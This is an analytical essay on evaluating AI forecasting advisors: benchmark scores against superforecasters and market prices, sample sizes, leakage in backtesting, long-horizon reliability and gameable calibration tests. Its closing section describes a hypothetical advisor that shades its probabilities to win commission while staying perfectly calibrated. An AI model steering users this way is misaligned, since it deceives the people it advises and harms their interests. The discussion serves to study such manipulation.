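The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports each score's rank correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The adjusted score reached 0.91, compared with 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a score of improvement over a reference forecast, and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is good evidence that adjusting scores is better than not adjusting them, though a simulation can only test the kinds of question selection its designers thought of.

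Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The paper described the index as strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Over hundreds of questions this incentive almost disappears, and the rankings don't change.

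A forecaster's index can also change when their forecasts haven't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts two years earlier and their lead over the market was still 0.0173 Brier points. The average difficulty γ̄ had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved, which lowered every entry's index. It is therefore a mistake to compare an index from April with one from August.

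### Parity with superforecasters

In 2024 the superforecasters beat the best language model on ForecastBench (p < 0.001). By autumn 2025 the adjusted Brier scores were 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

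The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests found no statistically significant difference, but one could still exist, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

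Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. But the institute also acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

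Good Judgment's other objection is that models can see the market price. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation of one forecast relied heavily on market-based trackers.

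The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, so the prices gave neither side an exclusive advantage. But they do change what a good score means, because a forecaster can get one by repeating the price.

### Who beats the market price?

Dominus checked this in August 2026 for the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. On the adjusted scale, before the average difficulty is added back, the market price scores exactly zero. Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average could vary by chance. After correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

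The correction matters because, among 527 tests, a few entries will look better than the market by chance. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had any real advantage, around two should still pass an ordinary test, and two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because of its position on the same leaderboard.

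Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they saw, but they faced a slightly harder test. Entrants saw a price from ten days before the forecasts were due, while the benchmark measures difficulty by the price on the due date. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Copying the older price would have earned an index of 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The other 69 beat it, some probably by luck.

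ForecastBench also runs its own standard models with and without the price. Without it, their median index was 51.5, barely above the 50 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, still lower than they would have scored by copying the price exactly. These models have no search tools, so the test provides little evidence about systems such as Cassi's. But a question about ending colds by 2040 may have no price, and a score that depends on seeing one is a poor guide to how well a model would answer that question.

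Vaticinus Research, a group that develops forecasting systems, tested whether AI models' forecasts add information to the market price. It fitted a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price, added the advisor's forecast, and measured how much the fit improved. Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score can't test this, because when everyone has answered the same questions, it changes every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Across 25 rounds, the forecasts of leading language models raised the log-likelihood by about 0.001 per question, which makes the actual outcomes roughly 0.1% more probable. The superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 0.09, or 9%, but that figure comes from one round and 23 people. AI systems with research tools did somewhat better than models without them.

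The price is also a better benchmark in some areas than in others. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. In those areas, an advisor could beat the price by correcting a known bias, without much insight into the particular event.

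### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by giving the same new questions to bots and to ten professional forecasters each season. In its spring 2026 tournament, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten members of the bot team by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot get onto the team.

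*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat the bot team by 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935). In the head-to-head scores below, a negative number means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
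| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is like giving the actual outcome a 49% probability when the professionals give it 60%, and a gap of 0.26 points is like giving it 59.8%. The large improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and the further change by summer was too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.784). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

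### How many questions it takes

The number of questions needed depends on the gap between two forecasters and on how much the difference in their scores varies from question to question. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²,

where d is the average gap and s is the standard deviation of the difference. On 99 shared questions in spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that s was about 18 points. With that much variation, about 100 questions are enough to detect a gap of 5 points. A gap of 1.25 points takes about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 seasons, and a gap of 0.26 points takes about 38,000.

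The invented advisors face the same difficulty. On every question, Birch's 40% is exactly right and the market's 50% is ten percentage points too high, but it would take about 750 questions to establish that Birch is better. If the market were only five points too high, it would take about 3,000.

These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. FutureSearch compares its systems question by question because the uncertainty around one system's Brier score mostly reflects how hard the questions are. Taking the difference between two systems' scores on each question removes much of that variation.

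Early rankings can mislead for the same reason. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. By April, as more questions resolved, three of them had dropped below the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to the main leaderboard.

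### Question selection

Even a large record can mislead if its questions are unrepresentative. Questions that resolve first tend to have short deadlines, and Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's resolved questions lean towards short horizons and questions based on datasets. A question about whether something will happen by December can resolve early only if it happens, so a record compiled in June contains too many events that happened. In 2024, Metaculus left early resolutions out of its interim rankings.

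A single question can greatly change an advisor's ranking. In those rankings, a Metaculus bot gave an event a 1% chance when the median bot gave it 62%. The event happened, and the bot lost 383 points. It ranked 40th among the bots but first in the comparison with the professionals, partly because the professionals hadn't answered that question.

Choosing which questions to answer causes a similar problem, whether or not the advisor does it deliberately. In spring 2026, a FutureSearch bot's average score would have put it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, which favours those that answer more questions, so it placed the bot 41st. ForecastBench requires answers to nearly all its questions. Its original design replaced a missing answer to a market question with the market's forecast. Karger and colleagues recognised that some would call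 this too generous. Later results support that criticism, since most entries would have scored better by leaving those answers blank.

Difficulty adjustment reduces selection effects but doesn't remove them. Dominus found that the average entry did better relative to the market on questions with prices near 50% than on nearly settled ones. The difference was 0.035 Brier points, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An advisor that answered only questions priced near 50% would therefore look better than it should. But correcting for the superforecasters' own mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

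### Correlated outcomes

A hundred questions may contain much less information than a hundred independent ones if their answers depend on the same event. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by the end of 2024. If the strain spread widely, many answers would be yes, and if not, nearly all would be no. An advisor that guessed right about the spread would seem to have been right 15 times.

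Metaculus reduces this effect by giving each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions count for half a question each, or 1.5 in total, and a group of 15 would count for 3.75. When Metaculus applied weights to its bot rankings in September 2024, one bot rose from 13th to 6th, mainly because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 forecasts instead of three. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus concedes that reasonable people could choose other weights.

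Weak correlation also matters if it runs through the whole record. If the score differences on n questions have an average correlation of r, they contain about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. With an average correlation of 0.05, 100 questions contain about as much information as 17 independent ones. Economic questions from the same month could easily be this correlated, since one recession would affect most of them. The sample sizes calculated above are therefore minimums.

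### Ambiguous resolution

Someone also has to decide how each question turned out. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 bot questions in spring 2026. FutureSearch, which uses AI to write and resolve questions, estimates that about 4% of the questions it generates are too unclear to use. Its automatic resolver made four mistakes when checked against an expert's answers to 100 questions.

Such mistakes lower the scores of accurate extreme claims more than those of cautious ones. Suppose an advisor correctly gives 2% to each of many unlikely events, and the resolver records the wrong outcome 4% of the time. The record will then show these events happening 5.8% of the time, and an advisor that said 6% would score better than the one that was right. The effect is strongest under the log score, where a 2% claim loses 3.9 points for a wrong "yes" but only 0.02 for a correct "no". Annulling unclear questions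 prevents such errors, but it also removes cases with messy outcomes, which could easily include a project to halve the number of colds in a country that doesn't routinely count them.

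## Applying a track record to unfamiliar questions

Astral Codex Ten also asked the two forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centre activity. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. This was bad news for the blog's writer, because the movement he belongs to had put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside the range where these systems are probably good, and he didn't give up hope.

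He argues that forecasters earn their records on questions such as who will win the next election or whether two countries will go to war within a year, and that there is much less evidence about how they do on distant, society-wide or strange events. He adds that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But he also called his reaction "a bad look". In the same article, he complains that people will refuse to trust AI forecasters, yet he had rejected them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

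Any question important enough to pay for differs somehow from the questions already scored, so a user who looks for a difference only after seeing an unwelcome number can always make this excuse. It helps to ask whether he would also have told his movement to ignore the systems if they had given a welcome 40%.

Parts of the treaty question are also ordinary. Forecasting tournaments regularly include questions like whether Washington and Beijing will open formal talks by a given date, and an advisor's record on diplomacy is good evidence about the answer. That record is much weaker evidence about how governments would behave if AI became far more powerful, or about whether the cryptographic checks would work.

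### Accuracy at longer horizons

Forecasts should get worse the further away a question's resolution date is, and *LEAP* (2026) found that they do for language models. It compared forecasts a model made in one pass with forecasts made by weighing pieces of evidence separately and then combining them. The one-pass forecasts put too much probability on a single option, and the combined forecasts' advantage grew with the number of days until the question resolved.

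On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions, long-range forecasts scored better than short-range ones, but nearly all of the difference comes from people giving more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions, which were probably easier. About 1,400 forecasts with more than five years to run had an average Brier score of 0.140, compared with 0.162 for about 36,000 forecasts with less than a year to run. Perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same probabilities would have expected scores of 0.118 and 0.138, which is almost the same gap. People also overestimated the chance that the event would happen, especially over longer periods. If AI advisors have the same bias, the treaty figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

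Errors also vary with the source of the question. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* had a Brier Index of 83.8 on ForecastBench's market questions, where it could see the price, and 62.7 on the dataset questions. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, without market prices, applying the same calibration correction to all questions raised the index by 1.48 points, and varying the correction by source raised it by 1.80. The main model showed no clear gain from recalibration, so the preliminary result is only weak evidence that calibration errors differ by source.

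A good average can also hide many bad answers. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested agents on 287 questions. The best agents matched the market consensus on the questions linked to Polymarket, but on about a quarter of all the questions, the agents did worse on average than if they had answered 50%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

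The best evidence from human forecasters on this problem comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, with deadlines ranging from a few years away to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

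| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But this treats the outcomes as independent, when rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. The Olympiad result alone gives 3.7 to 1, and the real weight of the evidence is somewhere between the two.

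This supports the claim that superforecasters do badly on AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about the treaty, which also depends on diplomacy. The experts made the larger errors on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

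The tournament's organisers also found that the people who did best on the near-term questions didn't have distinctive views about the long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so listening only to the most accurate people would barely change the estimates. Forecasting skill may still carry over to distant questions, since the participants were too similar in accuracy for 38 questions to separate them well, and nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right.

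A more promising approach is to look for near-term questions that bear on the distant one. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Treaty campaigners could likewise ask an advisor about intermediate steps, such as an agreement to allow inspections of a few data centres.

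### Backtesting

Few people can wait decades to test a forecast, so researchers often use backtesting. They take a question whose outcome is already known, ask it as if on some past date, and score the answer immediately. For example, an auditor could ask today for a fourteen-year forecast as if it were 2012. The hard part is making sure the advisor doesn't know the outcome.

The choice of questions can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that the press writes less about a company once it has shut down, so software that generates questions from later news will seldom produce one about that company. A question about a firm's results next year therefore suggests that the firm survived. They recommend keeping only questions for which an auditor could have confirmed every possible answer.

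Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. In one of Paleka and colleagues' examples, the search returned an older article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used four layers of protection, including a second model that read each result and removed suspicious ones. An audit by another model still flagged 21 of the 1,377 results that got through. These were only 1.5% of the results, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent had searched the web.

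The model's own memory is harder to deal with. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could follow an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. It compared 201 questions that had resolved before the models' training data ended with 276 that resolved afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, presumably because the models' training data contains so much about elections and wars.

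Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no forbidden information. An auditor who reads the reasoning therefore can't tell whether the forecast used a remembered outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) suggests that the instruction fails because a language model can't reliably identify which of its knowledge dates from before the cutoff.

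Part of Li and colleagues' gap may have a cause other than leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because models know more about the world close to the end of their training. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this recency effect from leakage, no matter how many questions are used. To tell them apart, an auditor needs outside information, such as a comparable model that can't have seen the answers.

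They also show that a little leakage can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would give an event 20% if it had no memory of the outcome, but a faint memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%. When the event happens, the Brier score falls from 0.64 to 0.16, which is 75% of the improvement from perfect memory. In their model, leakage is worst for outcomes that surprised people at the time and then received heavy press coverage. Unfortunately, these are the outcomes one would most like to use to test forecasts of unprecedented events.

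### Models that have read only old text

A model can't recall text it wasn't trained on. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text written before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has about half as many parameters and was trained on text published between 1700 and 1913.

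With such models, an auditor could score one-off claims that span decades without waiting for the outcomes. The auditor could ask TypewriterLM for the chance of a war between the European great powers by 1920, and Talkie for the chance that India would be independent by 1950. Comparing forecasts over one, ten and thirty years would show how quickly accuracy declines, and whether the models that are best at short range are also best at long range.

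The auditor would have to choose the questions carefully, because someone writing them in 2026 will think of the wars that happened and forget the ones that people feared but that never broke out. Taking questions from the newspapers of the time would help. The outcomes would also be strongly correlated, since the two world wars affected so much else.

Neither team has run this test yet. They have measured surprise, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the wording of a short description of an event. Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times rises after 1930, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for several historical models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, but not for a modern model. This is evidence that the cutoffs mostly work. But surprise doesn't measure the probability the models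 would have given to an event beforehand, and unfamiliar vocabulary could cause some of it.

The cutoffs aren't perfect either. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM gave a correct answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to a publication filed under the year its series began. On their strictest test, the models correctly recalled at most 0.1% of the events after their cutoffs.

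The models' weakness is a bigger obstacle for now. Under the same strict test, the best version of Talkie recalled 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2%. *Chronologic* (2026) found Talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* dismisses it as too poor at reasoning to forecast reliably. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie for another purpose, testing whether talking to it changed 240 people's views about morality in the past.

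The closest thing to a forecasting result comes from finance. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) reports that investment portfolios built with date-limited models did nearly as well as those built with models that had seen later text. But investment returns provide many repeated cases, which one-off claims lack.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on existential risk

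The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a good record on familiar questions does not make a forecaster's probabilities for unprecedented events reliable enough to guide public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. One is to count past cases, but human extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class. Another is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

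Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a track record can settle who is right about an unfamiliar question. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Ordinary scores also barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same except when it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

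Most of that difficulty disappears if F and G answer the same questions. Their scores then differ only when the true probability is below 1%, so an auditor can use only questions about events that rare. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. On these questions the average difference in Brier scores is ε²/3 and its variance is about ε³/3, so the number needed is about

1.645² × 3/ε ≈ 810.

The log score requires about 1,100 questions. An automated benchmark could include that many, although finding questions about events known to be so unlikely would take some work. Such a test could show whether an advisor exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether it exaggerates the risk of extinction from AI, so the objection about aliens still stands.

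A product manager at Metaculus replies in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that avoiding numbers doesn't avoid forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean many things. Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes. Metaculus's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. While the forecast was rising, Foreign Policy published an article that called an invasion unlikely, and Al Jazeera published one that ruled it out.

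In the reply's example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. If AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second 80%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after it imply at least a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe overall, ten times the stated figure. This helps the case for numbers, since nobody could have caught the mistake if the first person had only called the risk "negligible".

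Aryeh Englander, commenting on the blog then called AI Snake Oil, objected that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They answer this sort of objection by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. The disagreement is therefore partly about political legitimacy, a question no track record can resolve.

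Narayanan and Kapoor have support on the narrower point about evidence. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, agrees that data can inform such estimates but are mostly unreliable in the range that matters, and the tournament's near-zero correlations also support this view. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, where records can accumulate. The treaty is somewhere between these two cases, since it would be unprecedented but states have negotiated arms treaties before.

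### Mixing the advisor's number with a prior

A user who doesn't want to accept or reject the 1% outright can mix it with a prior, the probability they would have given without the advisor:

estimate = w × a + (1 − w) × b.

Here a is the advisor's probability, b is the prior, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that is higher the more the question resembles those the advisor has been tested on. The weight can be read as the chance that the advisor's skill carries over to this question. If it does, the user should adopt a, and if not, keep b.

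Suppose a campaigner's prior for the treaty is 10%. The diplomacy looks familiar but the technology and the time span don't, so the campaigner sets w at 0.5. FutureSearch's 1% then gives an estimate of 5.5%, and Preseen's 2.2% gives 6.1%. The next table uses the 1% figure.

| Weight on the advisor | Prior of 10% | Prior of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 1.4% |

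If the campaign is worth funding only when the treaty has at least a 2% chance, a campaigner with a 10% prior would have to set w above 0.89 for the advisor's 1% to change the decision. With a 3% prior, anything above 0.5 is enough. The choice of prior matters more here than the difference between the two systems, so the campaigner needs reasons for the 10% as much as FutureSearch needs them for the 1%. The result also depends on how the two numbers are mixed. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives less influence to the larger number, and would give 3.2% where the formula gives 5.5%. Users shouldn't set w very close to 1 for claims of tiny probabilities, because the chance of a flaw in the argument for such a probability can exceed the probability itself.

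The user should write down w and b before asking, to avoid adjusting them to suit the answer. The same weight then applies to good news, so an answer of 40% would have raised the campaigner's estimate only to 25%.

The weight doesn't have to be a pure guess. If an auditor has resolved questions with outcomes y (1 or 0) and some simple prior for each, such as a base rate, the weight that would have given the best average Brier score is

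w = Σ(a − b)(y − b) / Σ(a − b)².

The auditor can calculate w separately for each subject and for questions that took a month, a year and three years to resolve. If w falls from 0.9 to 0.6 over that range on diplomatic questions, a campaigner who uses 0.9 for the treaty is trusting the advisor too much. A campaigner who uses 0.1 needs a reason other than disliking the advisor's answer.

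## Calibration tests that can be gamed, and wagers as a remedy

A user who weights an advisor by its past record assumes that the record reflects skill, but a good calibration record may not. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first has noticed the pattern.

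The Brier score separates them because it is the sum of two parts, both calculated after grouping the days by forecast. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its days on which it rained. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group, and is lowest when each group contains only rainy or only dry days.

| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
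|---|---|---|---|
| 100% before rain, 0% before dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% before rain, 25% before dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The last forecaster is badly calibrated but has a much better Brier score than the one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise should use the Brier score, not calibration alone.

Calibration still has some value for users. With the losses used earlier (1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 3 for getting wet), someone who trusts the constant 50% forecast always carries the umbrella and loses 0.5 a day on average, compared with 1.5 for someone who never carries it. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that people who act on calibrated forecasts can't do better in the long run by switching to some other action whenever a particular forecast appears. But a forecaster who saw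 the pattern would reduce the user's loss to zero.

### Passing without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of rainy and dry days, provided it can choose its forecasts partly at random. Unlike the forecaster who always says 50%, it doesn't even need to know how often it rains. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

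The forecaster must randomise because otherwise it could rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, which would make every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Randomising prevents this if the weather can't depend on the forecaster's random choice that day.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary rainmaker, who picks the weather to make the forecaster look bad. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster rounds its forecasts, say to multiples of 10%. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, which may include random choices, it could work out the chance of rain each day and announce the rounded figure, saying 70% whenever the chance was between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the frequency of rain would fall within 5 points of that range, so the error would be at most 10 points. So for every plan the rainmaker might have,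 the forecaster has a reply that keeps the error within that limit.

The forecaster doesn't know the plan, so it needs one method that works against all of them. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that such a method exists. In a finite game where both players can randomise, if every plan of the opponent has a reply that achieves a certain result on average, then one randomised plan achieves that result on average against all of the opponent's plans. Logic alone doesn't guarantee this, because each plan might need a different reply.

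Randomising helps a forecaster as it helps a player in a coin game who wins by showing the same side as the opponent. A player who knew the opponent's plan could win at least half the time. Without knowing it, the player can still win half the time on average against any opponent by tossing the coin, but not by always showing heads. Similarly, some randomised method of forecasting keeps the expected calibration error small whatever the rainmaker does. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough for an error of 10 points, and a million days for an error of 1 point.

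The minimax proof doesn't construct a method, but *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a simple one. The forecaster searches its record for two neighbouring forecasts, such as 40% and 50%, where it has rained more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one. It then picks one of the two at random. Rain improves the record if the forecaster picked 50% and worsens it if the forecaster picked 40%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds of picking each forecast, the expected effects nearly cancel whatever the weather.

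### Manipulable tests

A stricter test of the same kind doesn't help. A test here is any rule that takes a list of forecasts and outcomes and returns a pass or a fail, and a fair test nearly always passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can also pass any fair test, on any sequence of outcomes. As before, a forecaster who knew how the outcomes arose could pass by telling the truth, so by the minimax theorem a randomised method can pass without that knowledge.

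Researchers call a test manipulable if a forecaster who knows nothing can randomize their forecasts in a way that will very probably pass, whatever happens. Shmaya extended an earlier result about manipulable tests to those that use an endless record, under a mild mathematical condition.

An auditor who knows something about how outcomes arise can avoid this result. Suppose everyone agrees that the outcomes are tosses of one biased coin, and the forecaster claims to know the bias. The auditor can require a single number and compare it with the frequency of heads, so an ignorant forecaster has to guess. But *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that if the forecaster may be unsure of the bias and revise its forecasts as it learns, an ignorant forecaster can again manipulate every fair test with a fixed number of tosses. Sandroni and Shmaya construct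 a test that can't be manipulated, but it needs an infinite record.

The auditor can also ask what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) require the forecaster to submit a complete theory, with a forecast for every possible history. Their test uses these extra forecasts, and no random way of choosing theories passes it on every sequence. But they don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, and they don't confidently recommend the test. This approach may suit AI advisors better than people, because an auditor can run a frozen copy of a model on thousands of invented histories.

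Another remedy is to test several forecasters on the same dates. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes the cross-calibration test of the economists Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, which checks how often events happen for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one advisor always gives a 50% chance of rain, while another gives 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest. Both could pass an ordinary calibration test. But if it rains on 90% of the days when the second advisor says 90%, the first advisor fails the cross-calibration test because it said 50% on those days.

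An advisor who gives the true probabilities will pass this test whatever the others say. If the group includes such an advisor, an ignorant one can pass only in a set of cases that is small in a topological sense, which doesn't necessarily mean improbable. The test is also weak if all the advisors use similar models and sources, because they will tend to make the same forecasts.

### Informed advisors who shade their forecasts

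An advisor that knows the true probabilities can also pass a calibration test while steering the user. Suppose an advisor earns a commission on each investment a client makes. Of 100 projects, 50 have a 70% chance of success and the other 50 have a 10% chance. The client invests whenever the advisor states a chance of at least 50%, gaining $1,000 from each success and losing $1,000 from each failure.

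If the advisor is honest, the client invests in the 50 good projects and can expect to gain $20,000. But the advisor could mix 25 of the bad projects with the good ones and say 50% for all 75. On average, 37.5 of them will succeed, which is half, and the other 25 projects still get an accurate 10%. The advisor is perfectly calibrated and earns 50% more commission, while the client's expected gain falls to zero.

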